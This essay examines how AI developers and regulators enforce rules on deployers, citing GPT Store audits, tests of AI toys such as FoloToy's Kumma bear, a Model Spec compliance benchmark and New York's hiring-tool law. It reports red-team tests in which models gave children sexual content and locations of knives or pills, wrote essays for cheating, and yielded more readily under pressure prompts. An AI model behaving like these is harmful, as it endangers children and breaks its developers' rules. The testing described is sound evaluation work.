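The model also provides an argument for flexible rules. In another of Scholz's hypothetical cases, firms cooperate if they value a dollar next year at 67 cents or more today. Letting cooperative firms use methods that cost 10% less lowers that threshold to 23 cents, while raising the cost of compliance by less than 2% lifts it to 92 cents. The size of these changes depends on the payoffs he chose, but they show how participation could help by finding cheaper methods, and why a regulator may have to choose between a strict standard and firms' cooperation.

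Tit-for-tat doesn't work if the regulator can't tell who evaded. Scholz represents this uncertainty as a longer wait between rounds. If the agency takes two years to detect evasion instead of one, a dollar of future payoff is worth 64 cents to the firm today instead of 80. If the agency never detects it, the firm does best by always evading. Developers often can't detect evasion when they require human review or release open-weight models. A company that returns under a new account also erases the record that tit-for-tat relies on.

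A regulator could respond to this uncertainty by permanently refusing to cooperate with any firm that has too many violations. Scholz notes that this discourages occasional cheating but gives a blacklisted firm no reason to improve.

In 1988, Winston Harrington proposed a related approach in which the regulator divides firms into cooperative and non-cooperative groups. This can greatly increase the long-run penalty for violations even when fines are limited (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005), which could help explain why firms comply despite small fines. However, Cason and Gangadharan's *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage* (2006) found that people in the laboratory changed their behaviour less sharply than Harrington's model predicts.

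### Responsive regulation

In a 1992 book, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a more detailed version of this approach, which they called responsive regulation. Scholz assumes that firms want only to minimise their costs, while Braithwaite assumes that many respond to explanation and appeals to responsibility. Both conclude that regulators should be forgiving at first and tough when necessary. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the result as arguably the most influential enforcement model of recent years.

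The best-known part of responsive regulation is the enforcement pyramid. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes a typical one, in which the regulator first explains the purpose of the rule, then moves to warning letters or civil penalties, and finally to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. The regulator moves up when a firm makes no genuine effort to comply. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Braithwaite (2007) adds that the regulator should move back down once the firm cooperates, and should listen to objections and explain its disapproval throughout.

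A developer such as Anthropic could also explain the rule first and then apply its existing penalties, starting with the mildest. Even if the developer set the safety rule alone, it could let deployers help design this sequence, which would give them some say without weakening the rule.

One objection to a gentle start is that the first offence goes unpunished. In the invented example, a company with a 15% chance of detection each year would go almost seven years, on average, before its first warning, saving $40,000 a year. A defender of the pyramid can reply that many firms comply without a threat, and that the regulator can watch a firm more closely after the first warning. This reply is convincing only if the regulator already detects violations fairly often.

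Another objection is that persuasion works on reluctant firms only if the regulator is able and willing to use the most severe penalty, at the top of the pyramid, and it may not be. In *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, Braithwaite (2005) accepts that such penalties are expensive and require a capable state, but he answers that a regulator can afford them if it needs them only occasionally, because the lower levels are cheap. An AI developer can close a customer's account at very little administrative cost, but that doesn't help if the customer can open another.

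Some violations also seem too serious for a regulator or developer to start with persuasion. If a deployer knowingly lets its product generate sexual images of children, the developer should cut off the deployer's access immediately. The theory allows this, since *Responsive regulation* presents starting with mild measures as a presumption, which a regulator can set aside. But the more exceptions a regulator makes, the less firms can predict how it will treat them, and the threat of escalation works best when firms can predict it.

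### When the rule-maker earns money from the firm it polices

A model developer loses revenue when it shuts down a violator, as does a cloud company that monitors customers on the developer's behalf, whereas a public regulator normally doesn't.

In Scholz's example, strict enforcement gains the agency 25 tons, whatever the firm does. If leniency brought the agency political support that it valued as much as 26 tons, it would always be lenient, and the firm would evade every year. Scholz calls this the enforcement equivalent of capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. A customer's fees could make a developer lenient in the same way.

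Suppose the homework company pays its developer $20,000 a year and a large tutoring company pays the same developer $5 million. Both skip the required safeguard, and the developer expects either violation to cost it $200,000 in legal trouble and bad publicity. The developer would therefore gain by cutting off the homework company but lose by cutting off the tutoring company. A scandal at the tutoring company would probably cost the developer more than $200,000, but it would have to cost $5 million to match a year's fees.

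Customers who know this will take the threat of suspension less seriously. Suppose a company has the same costs as the homework company, but the developer would suspend it only one time in five after catching it. With a 15% yearly chance of being caught, its yearly chance of suspension is 3% and its expected loss is $9,000, so it wouldn't pay for even the $12,000 safeguard. Competition between developers weakens the threat further, because a customer that can easily move to another model loses less when it is suspended. Giving enforcement decisions to someone who doesn't depend on customers' fees, such as an outside auditor, would reduce the developer's conflict of interest.

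A developer can easily enforce rules against a small deployer that has no other supplier, and may leave it to do safety work that the developer could do itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a regulator can make this worse. In its mathematical model, a developer builds an AI model with some level of safety, a deployer can then improve it, and the two share the revenue.

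In Laufer and colleagues' model, a developer and a deployer with equal costs and an even split of the revenue reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, and each does half the work. Suppose a regulator then requires the deployer alone to reach 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the deployer has to make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises by about 30%, and the deployer's almost disappears. The damage is greater when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

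Binding both companies gives a much better result. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the deployer must raise the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than without regulation. Both wanted to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part. So in a negotiation, deployers might reasonably accept a stricter rule if the developer also has to meet one.

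Laufer and colleagues' model assumes that both companies obey the minimum standards and that safer products earn more. The second assumption doesn't always hold for the homework company, which may lose customers at sign-up if it adds an age check. When safety reduces sales, a joint promise to invest in it is worth less to both companies, and a regulator would have to rely more on detection and penalties.

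## Tests of products built on commercial models

Researchers and consumer groups can test an AI product's safeguards by talking to it. They have done this with customised chatbots and children's toys, many of which run on OpenAI's models. The people who built these products had to follow conditions set by others.

### Custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store

OpenAI lets users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in its GPT Store. The builder writes the chatbot's instructions, and OpenAI's model produces the answers. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 GPTs against three of OpenAI's rules, which forbid academic dishonesty, violations of other people's privacy, and GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship.

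The researchers collected the GPTs by searching the store for words related to each rule, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". The searches returned 821 GPTs, but they dropped 19 that had no description and 20 that had technical problems. The sample isn't typical of the store, because a GPT that appears in a search for "girlfriend" may well have been built to provide the companionship that OpenAI forbids.

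OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten questions for each GPT, based on its title and description. Some asked directly for something forbidden, such as steps for building a tool to monitor a person online without consent. Others hid the request in a story or role-play. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of 30 answers to see whether people agreed on what counted as a violation. They mostly agreed on answers to the direct questions, but their agreement on answers to the disguised ones was little better than chance. The main test therefore used only direct questions, five for each GPT.

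GPT-4o also judged the answers. OpenAI's rules are short and often ambiguous, so Rodriguez and colleagues expanded each one into detailed criteria with examples. They then compared GPT-4o's verdicts with one person's on 40 answers. The two disagreed once, and GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.975. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were violations with the share of violations that GPT-4o flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

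A GPT failed if any of its five answers broke the rule. By that standard, 459 GPTs (58.7%) failed, but the rate varied greatly among the three groups.

| Group | What OpenAI forbids | GPTs with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic | GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship | 98.0% |
| Academic | Academic dishonesty | About two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | Compromising other people's privacy | 7.4% |

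The judge's small errors add up because one bad answer is enough to fail a GPT. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1.5% of acceptable answers, it would fail about 7% of the GPTs whose answers were all acceptable, which is roughly the entire failure rate for cybersecurity GPTs. Forty labelled answers are too few to rule out that error rate. But errors of this size could not explain the results for the other two groups.

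The academic figure depends more on how one reads the rule. A student might study an essay as a model or hand it in as her own, and the chatbot can't distinguish the two cases. The researchers' criteria forbid a GPT to complete assignments for students or write text for them to submit. OpenAI might judge some of these cases more leniently. But five blunt questions will miss violations that appear only in longer conversations, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound.

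One of the most widely used GPTs in the academic group wrote a complete university essay on request, although its builder advertised it for searching and summarising documents. Overall, a GPT's popularity was almost unrelated to whether it passed. Builders with many users were apparently no more careful than builders with few, even though they presumably had more to lose from a scandal.

The paper gives no date for the tests. Its first version appeared in February 2025, so the results probably describe the store in late 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. OpenAI has since changed its models and policies, and the rates may be quite different now.

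OpenAI did little with the findings at first. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to the company, which expressed interest five days later and asked them to report each GPT through a public form. They considered this unfeasible for so many GPTs. After another two weeks, seven of the GPTs they had reported had disappeared from the store, including ones for academic cheating and for sexual guidance to teenagers. OpenAI may have disagreed with some of the researchers' verdicts, or acted on more of them later.

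Cost probably didn't keep OpenAI from checking the GPTs. The researchers paid $10.06 in model fees to write the questions and judge the answers for all 782. They estimate that five minutes of a human moderator's time on a single GPT would cost more than £1 in wages. OpenAI could therefore have very cheaply raised the chance of detecting violations, at least those that show up in a short chat.

Outsiders can't easily check GPTs. OpenAI offers no API access to them, so the researchers automated the ChatGPT website, which they acknowledge broke OpenAI's terms of service.

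### FoloToy's teddy bear

In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, bought four talking toys to test what they would discuss with a child. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025) describes the results. One, a small plastic robot, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The other three were Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3, a robot on wheels; and a stuffed rocket from the company Curio.

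Kumma cost $99 and ran on GPT-4o unless its owner chose a different model. With GPT-4o, it listed likely places in a house to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes also told the child to ask an adult. When the testers switched it to Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, it explained step by step how to strike a match. GPT-4o did not give these instructions, but news coverage of OpenAI's response often did not distinguish between the two models' answers.

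GPT-4o produced the sexual content. In short exchanges about adult topics, Kumma usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it described sexual practices in detail and raised new ones without being asked, including teacher-student and parent-child role-play.

The testers introduced the subject of sex themselves and concede that a child is unlikely to ask the questions they did, so their test doesn't show how often such conversations happen in homes. But the safeguard weakened during a long conversation, which is a serious fault in a toy that a child may talk to all afternoon. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

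The other two toys did better. Curio's rocket mostly refused to discuss dangerous objects or changed the subject, and it kept to its limits in longer conversations. Miko 3 usually referred the child to a grown-up, although it told the child where to find matches. It also stored very little of each conversation, so it had less opportunity to drift towards an adult subject. Murray and colleagues point out that this may make the toy less engaging. A company that wants children to keep talking may not be willing to limit a toy's memory in this way.

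Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI why it let other companies use its models in products for children. OpenAI referred PIRG to its usage policies, which require customers to keep minors safe. It also said it offers companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not establish whether toy companies were using those tools or were required to.

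The consumer group's report on FoloToy's $99 bear came out on 13 November 2025. Within a week OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). The report prompted the suspension, as OpenAI's own monitoring had either missed the bear's explicit conversations or not led OpenAI to act on them.

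Kumma was back on sale by 12 December, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article. PIRG told The National (2025) that FoloToy had changed the toy after an internal safety audit. The suspension may well have prompted the audit, but the publicity may have too, and the two came too close together to separate their effects. OpenAI's leverage was also limited because Kumma already worked with at least one other developer's model.

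Futurism reported that FoloToy later claimed to offer GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, and that OpenAI disputed the claim. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not have, or it may have been using the model through an account that OpenAI had not linked to the company, in which case the suspension had failed. Parents could not tell which was true from the company's website.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, found similar problems that January when it tested Miko 3, the Bondu toy and Grem, another Curio toy. All three had safeguards around sensitive topics, but 27% of their answers were unsuitable for children.

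This figure can't be compared directly with the 58.7% from the GPT Store, which is a share of products rather than answers. If each answer had an independent 27% chance of being unsuitable, a toy would give at least one unsuitable answer to five questions about 79% of the time. Both figures also depend on the questions asked. Testers who ask about drugs and self-harm will get more bad answers than a four-year-old who asks for a story.

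Common Sense Media also found toys labeled 13+ whose advertising showed children aged three to eight. Such a label can make a company appear to respect an age limit even if it does nothing to keep younger children from using the toy.

### Signing up as a toy company

In its next test, published in March 2026, PIRG examined how a toy company gets access to a model. The group signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. The name suggested that it planned to build AI toys.

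The testers applied to five developers for access to their models. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked what the testers intended to do with its models and whether their product was for minors.

PIRG then built, on three of the platforms, chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic's questions did not prevent PIRG from building a simulated toy on its platform.

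That isn't necessarily a failure of Anthropic's vetting, since Anthropic permits products for minors if they have extra safeguards. When a customer answers honestly about children, Anthropic can send it the relevant guidelines and watch the account more closely. The sign-up test shows that Anthropic asks a useful question, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic takes either step or whether the question makes products safer.

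Google had a stronger reason to ask developers whether their products were for under-18s. Gadget Review reports that Google's terms forbid developers to use Gemini, its main family of models, in such products, and names toys that use it anyway. Asking at sign-up would have stopped an honest toy company that had not read the terms. A dishonest company could have lied, but Google would then have had a record of the lie, which would make a later suspension easier to justify.

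PIRG never sold its imitation bear, so it tested developers' vetting but not their enforcement. A developer that gives almost anyone access to its models might still catch a dangerous toy once children start using it. OpenAI has relied on this kind of monitoring since it stopped reviewing products before launch. FoloToy's case suggests that the monitoring can fail badly, but it is only one case, and it became public because PIRG was looking for problems. If OpenAI quietly stopped other toys, they would not have appeared in the news.

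Easy sign-up also weakens enforcement. If a developer asks only for an email address and a credit card, a suspended toymaker could probably open a new account the same day. To prevent this, the developer would have to check who owns the company behind each account, which costs more than asking about its plans and would slow down thousands of harmless customers.

PIRG found more than two dozen toys whose online marketing claimed that they ran on leading AI models. FoloToy's dispute with OpenAI shows why this count of advertising claims shouldn't be read as a count of customers, and a company whose toy uses a cheaper model has every reason to advertise a better-known one. A developer therefore can't find all its toy customers by reading adverts. It has to compare the products companies sell with how their accounts use its models.

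The GPT Store and toy tests are good evidence that companies and individuals often break imposed conditions when AI developers do little to check compliance. The tests don't show whether the same builders would have complied more often with rules they had helped negotiate, because none of the tests included builders who had negotiated their rules.

If OpenAI had tested every GPT with five questions before publication, the failure rate might have been much lower under the same imposed rules. A fair comparison would need two groups of similar companies that use the same model and face the same monitoring and penalties, with only one group having a say in the rules.

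### Violations that come from the model

A deployer can break a content rule just by passing on the model's output. Rodriguez and colleagues tested this by asking plain ChatGPT the same questions, first with GPT-4 and then with GPT-4o. They were able to repeat the test for 688 of the 782 GPTs.

Plain GPT-4 failed on the same questions in 348 (91%) of the 382 cases where a customised GPT in this group had failed. Overall, 55.5% of the customised versions failed, against 52.6% for plain GPT-4, so the builders' changes added about three percentage points to the failure rate. Part of that gap may be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The results for GPT-4o were almost identical.

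Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations originate in the model. This is true in the sense that OpenAI could have prevented many of them by training its models to refuse. But it doesn't excuse the builders, who could have written their own instructions. If the homework company forgets to tell its model not to write essays and the model writes them, the company has left out a safeguard that was its job to add, even though the behaviour comes from the model.

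Builders very rarely made the model safer. The customised GPT passed only 14 of the 362 sets of questions that plain GPT-4 failed. The comparison can't show whether the other builders tried to improve safety. Most builders were probably individuals working on small projects, not companies with safety staff, so professional deployers may do better.

The idea that GPTs inherit their violations from the underlying models does not fit the romantic group well. OpenAI's rule concerns GPTs dedicated to companionship, and only the builder decides a GPT's purpose. Playing along with one leading question does not make plain ChatGPT a companion product. Several romantic GPTs also had fixed romantic personas or links to similar chatbots on other sites, and the plain models produced neither.

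The toys offer some further evidence that deployers can make a difference. The limits on Curio's rocket held up over long conversations, while those on the Kumma bear did not. The two toys may use related models, since Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. But Curio also lists Perplexity, another AI company, and doesn't disclose which model it uses, so the rocket may simply have had a better model.

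GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and a deployer choosing a model today would want results for newer ones. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested several models against OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution, two documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. These documents are separate from the usage policies that bind customers, but a deployer who reads them might reasonably expect the model to behave as described and leave out safeguards that would duplicate that behavior.

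Rhodes and Singer extracted individual rules from the documents and kept those that a model could follow or break in a single answer. For each rule they prepared four messages: a direct request, a scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers. The researchers classed a rule as "hard" if its wording contained a term such as "must" or "shall", so a "hard" rule was not necessarily an important one.

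GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard rules in 58 of 160 tests, or 36%, and it broke 71% of those rules at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke hard rules from Anthropic's own document in 3 of 87 tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in none of 88.

This comparison puts OpenAI at a disadvantage. All the models, including those from Google and Meta, scored better on Anthropic's document, so its rules are probably easier to follow. The version of GPT-4o in the test was also sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec. Rhodes and Singer therefore ran a smaller test with GPT-5.5, which is four months newer than that edition, using only the direct requests and the attempts at pressure. GPT-5.5 broke the hard rules 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. The two Claude models broke the same rules 22% and 23% of the time, even though OpenAI did not write them for Claude.

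The exact rates are uncertain. When judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored the same 40 answers, GPT-4o's violation rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Rhodes and Singer acknowledge that they sometimes lost a rule's exceptions when they extracted it, so a model that correctly applied an exception would count as breaking the rule. They also left out 88 rules that they could have tested only by asking for prohibited content. Models probably follow those rules most reliably, so leaving them out makes the models look worse. The test comes from a workshop paper by two employees of a company, Confidential Core AI, and other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on a particular number.

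The effect of pressure may matter more to deployers than the overall rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's compliance score was 0.21 lower under pressure than for direct requests, while the Claude models' scores stayed about the same. A deployer that tested a product based on GPT-4o with a few polite questions would get too good an impression of it, as would a parent after a short chat with Kumma. Choosing a model that complies more reliably under pressure might improve compliance more than rewriting the instructions, but it might also cost more.

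How much of a deployer's non-compliance comes from the underlying model depends on the rule. For rules about what a product may write, most failures in the GPT Store also appeared in the plain model. A missing age check or a careless human reviewer can't come from the model, because it doesn't provide age checks or reviewers.

Inherited violations also affect which content rules are fair. If the developer's model breaks a rule in a third of tests, a small deployer has to build filters to correct a fault it did not cause and can't fix in the model itself. In a negotiation, the homework company could reasonably ask the developer to publish how often its model follows each rule and to accept responsibility for failures that also occur in the plain model.

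## Checks on compliance with laws that bind deployers

A company that dislikes a model developer's conditions can look for another developer, but the law still applies to it. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which binds employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Researchers and state auditors have since checked how well employers comply and how well the city enforces the law.

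These hiring tools include software that scores tests or ranks applications, and most are not built on frontier models such as Claude or GPT. But most employers lease the tool from a vendor that trained the model, so they count as deployers here. An employer knows how much a score counts in its decisions, and the vendor knows how the model produces it, much as the homework company knows its pupils and Anthropic knows Claude. Compliance rates in hiring can't predict those of chatbot companies, but in both cases it is difficult to check from outside what a deployer does with someone else's model.

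### What New York City requires of employers

In New York City, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city what the tool will assess. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains these duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

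The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

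Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. If a tool advances women at half the rate of men, the employer complies with this law by publishing that fact, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

A violation costs between $500 and $1,500 a day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, based on the top rate every day. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so an employer that screens 1,000 people with an unaudited tool might have committed one violation or 1,000. Rejected applicants can't sue under this law, so enforcement depends on DCWP, which acts mainly on complaints.

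### How public rule-making narrowed the law

The city council passed the law in 2021 and left DCWP to write the detailed rules, which it did through consultation. CIO Dive reports that the agency published a first draft in September 2022, held a hearing in November, revised the draft in December and held another hearing in January before settling the final text. It also postponed the starting date twice.

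The council's text covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The law applies if an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. It doesn't apply if the employer weights all three equally, even though the same tool may still determine who gets the job. Only the employer knows which weights it uses.

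Gerchick and colleagues cite Groves and colleagues, who analyzed the public comments and found that industry lobbying shaped the definition. Lobbying also helped limit the audits to race and sex, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the 19 online comments from the second round. Commenters included the Society for Human Resource Management, the software company Workday, the New York Civil Liberties Union, and several firms that sell bias audits. The hospital group NYU Langone asked the city to consider exempting health care. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year and argued that waiting ten business days after notifying candidates would prolong staff shortages.

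The hospitals didn't get an exemption, and the ten-day wait remained. But the city's guidance lets employers post one general notice on their website, so they need to wait only once rather than for every vacancy. One change widened the law. According to Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, an earlier draft covered only tools refined with certain statistical tests, and the final rules dropped that condition.

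A narrower definition can also make compliance look better. Suppose 100 employers use hiring tools and 20 of them publish audits. If the law covers all 100, the compliance rate is 20%. If it covers only 25, including those 20, the rate is 80%, but applicants still have 20 audits to read.

### Searching for audits as an applicant would

Wright and colleagues examined what applicants could see. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. The employers came mostly from a list of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

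| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues explain why the 5% in the bottom row can't be read as a compliance rate. An employer without a published report may not use a hiring tool at all, or may use one and have decided, correctly or not, that the law doesn't cover it. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have kept its audit private or posted it where the students didn't look. It may also have sent its notices by email, which the law allows.

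Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a term that covers both groups.

The 18 reports aren't an exact count of compliant employers either, because a cautious company may publish an audit that the law doesn't require. One employer in the study published its report with a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

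Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed employers on the researchers' behalf, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said that the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The other said it still used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed its behaviour without producing an audit. The survey can't show how many employers were ready for the law, because few replied and violators had reason to keep quiet or claim an exemption.

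Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense for an employer. Publishing it gives applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case, which may cost more than the city's fine. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. If publishing a bad audit raised the yearly chance of such a settlement by two percentage points, the expected cost would be $7,300. If an employer that hid the audit had a 1% chance of paying the city's theoretical maximum, its expected fine would be about $5,500, so it would save money by hiding the audit.

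These probabilities are invented, but some evidence suggests that employers do this. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit.

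At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This may be compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Their ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had a 9-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all reports that size would contain at least one. Neither finding includes the audits that employers kept private.

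In 83% of the audits, the employer also didn't know the race or sex of some people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratio. The tool in the earlier example advanced 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.8. Suppose it also assessed 50 people of unknown sex, all of whom were women. If it rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio rises to 1.2.

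Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share would fall to 28%. The 28% figure seems more realistic, but people who decline to state their race or sex may differ from those who do.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool's effect on real applicants. The city allows auditors to use test data when there isn't enough real data, but sets no standard for the test data. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports, and in at least one case they generated applicants' scores at random. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to share results from the same analyses, so a reader can't tell how any one of these companies treats its applicants. An employer can follow these rules and still publish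 an audit that would not reveal discrimination in its own hiring.

Other failings look more like violations. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although employers must publish it. They found new reports in 2024 to replace only 13 of the 25 from 2023, even though an audit is valid for one year. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools, and a few may not yet have been due for a new audit when the search ended.

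### What state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

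If all 17 potential problems were real, the agency had detected about 6% of them in documents that anyone could read online. DLA Piper says the agency had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller counted potential problems rather than companies, so one employer might account for several, and nobody has tested them in a hearing.

The result also cannot be extended to employers in general. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither review covered employers that had published no audit, so the city checked only companies that had made some effort to comply.

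Employers that did not disclose their use of hiring software had little reason to fear complaints. The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would receive few complaints, because an applicant who gets no notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected her.

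DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources made it rely on complaints. But its own records are weak evidence that violations are rare, since it found one problem where other reviewers found 17. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to route complaints properly, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to look for violators before receiving a complaint, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

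Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by mid-2025, while Timko and Schmidt report that such actions have been rare and that the agency did not check whether companies had fixed the problems. Neither their account nor DLA Piper's mentions a fine. Both sources have an interest in the subject, since DLA Piper advises employers on compliance and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

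Employers had a say in New York City's Local Law 144, and the city hardly enforced it, so the law isn't evidence that employers ignore laws written without their agreement. A negotiated law with the same helpline and reviewers might not have improved compliance.

Some of the problems have fairly simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits in a standard format with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. With both changes, a missing audit would probably indicate a violation, because an inspector would only have to establish that the employer used such a tool. But employers who barely look at the scores would also have to get audits, a burden the narrower definition avoided.

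### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on more of the supply chain than New York's law does. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, covers deployers in the Act's narrower sense, such as the employer that uses a hiring tool or the school that buys the homework helper. It applies only to high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and marking exams.

These users must follow the provider's instructions and give competent people the authority to oversee the system. They must make sure that any input data they control suits the system's purpose. They must watch for problems, and if the system seems dangerous, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and users must tell people when a high-risk system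 helps make decisions about them.

The logs may be especially useful. An inspector in New York has little besides the employer's word for how much a score affected a decision. Logs could show that a manager approved 200 recommendations in an hour, though they won't show whether she thought carefully about them.

A firm that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model has heavier duties because the Act treats it as a provider. If the homework company added a feature for marking exams, it would have to manage the feature's risks, document how it works and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The company would probably not have these duties if its product only explained fractions.

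Under Article 25, a company that uses an AI system becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider without writing any code. The chatbot's original provider would then have to give the employer information and technical help, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore use its terms to limit what it owes such customers.

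Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components. The agreement must specify what information, access and help each supplier will give. A large developer can meet this requirement with standard terms that the homework company can only accept, so the article doesn't guarantee the company a chance to negotiate. It is hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads a copy.

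A company that retrains a general-purpose model can take on separate duties, because under the Act the modified model may count as a new one. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects very few downstream firms to be affected. An industry code of practice sets out a model developer's duties, but the homework company could probably retrain a small model on maths textbooks without taking them on.

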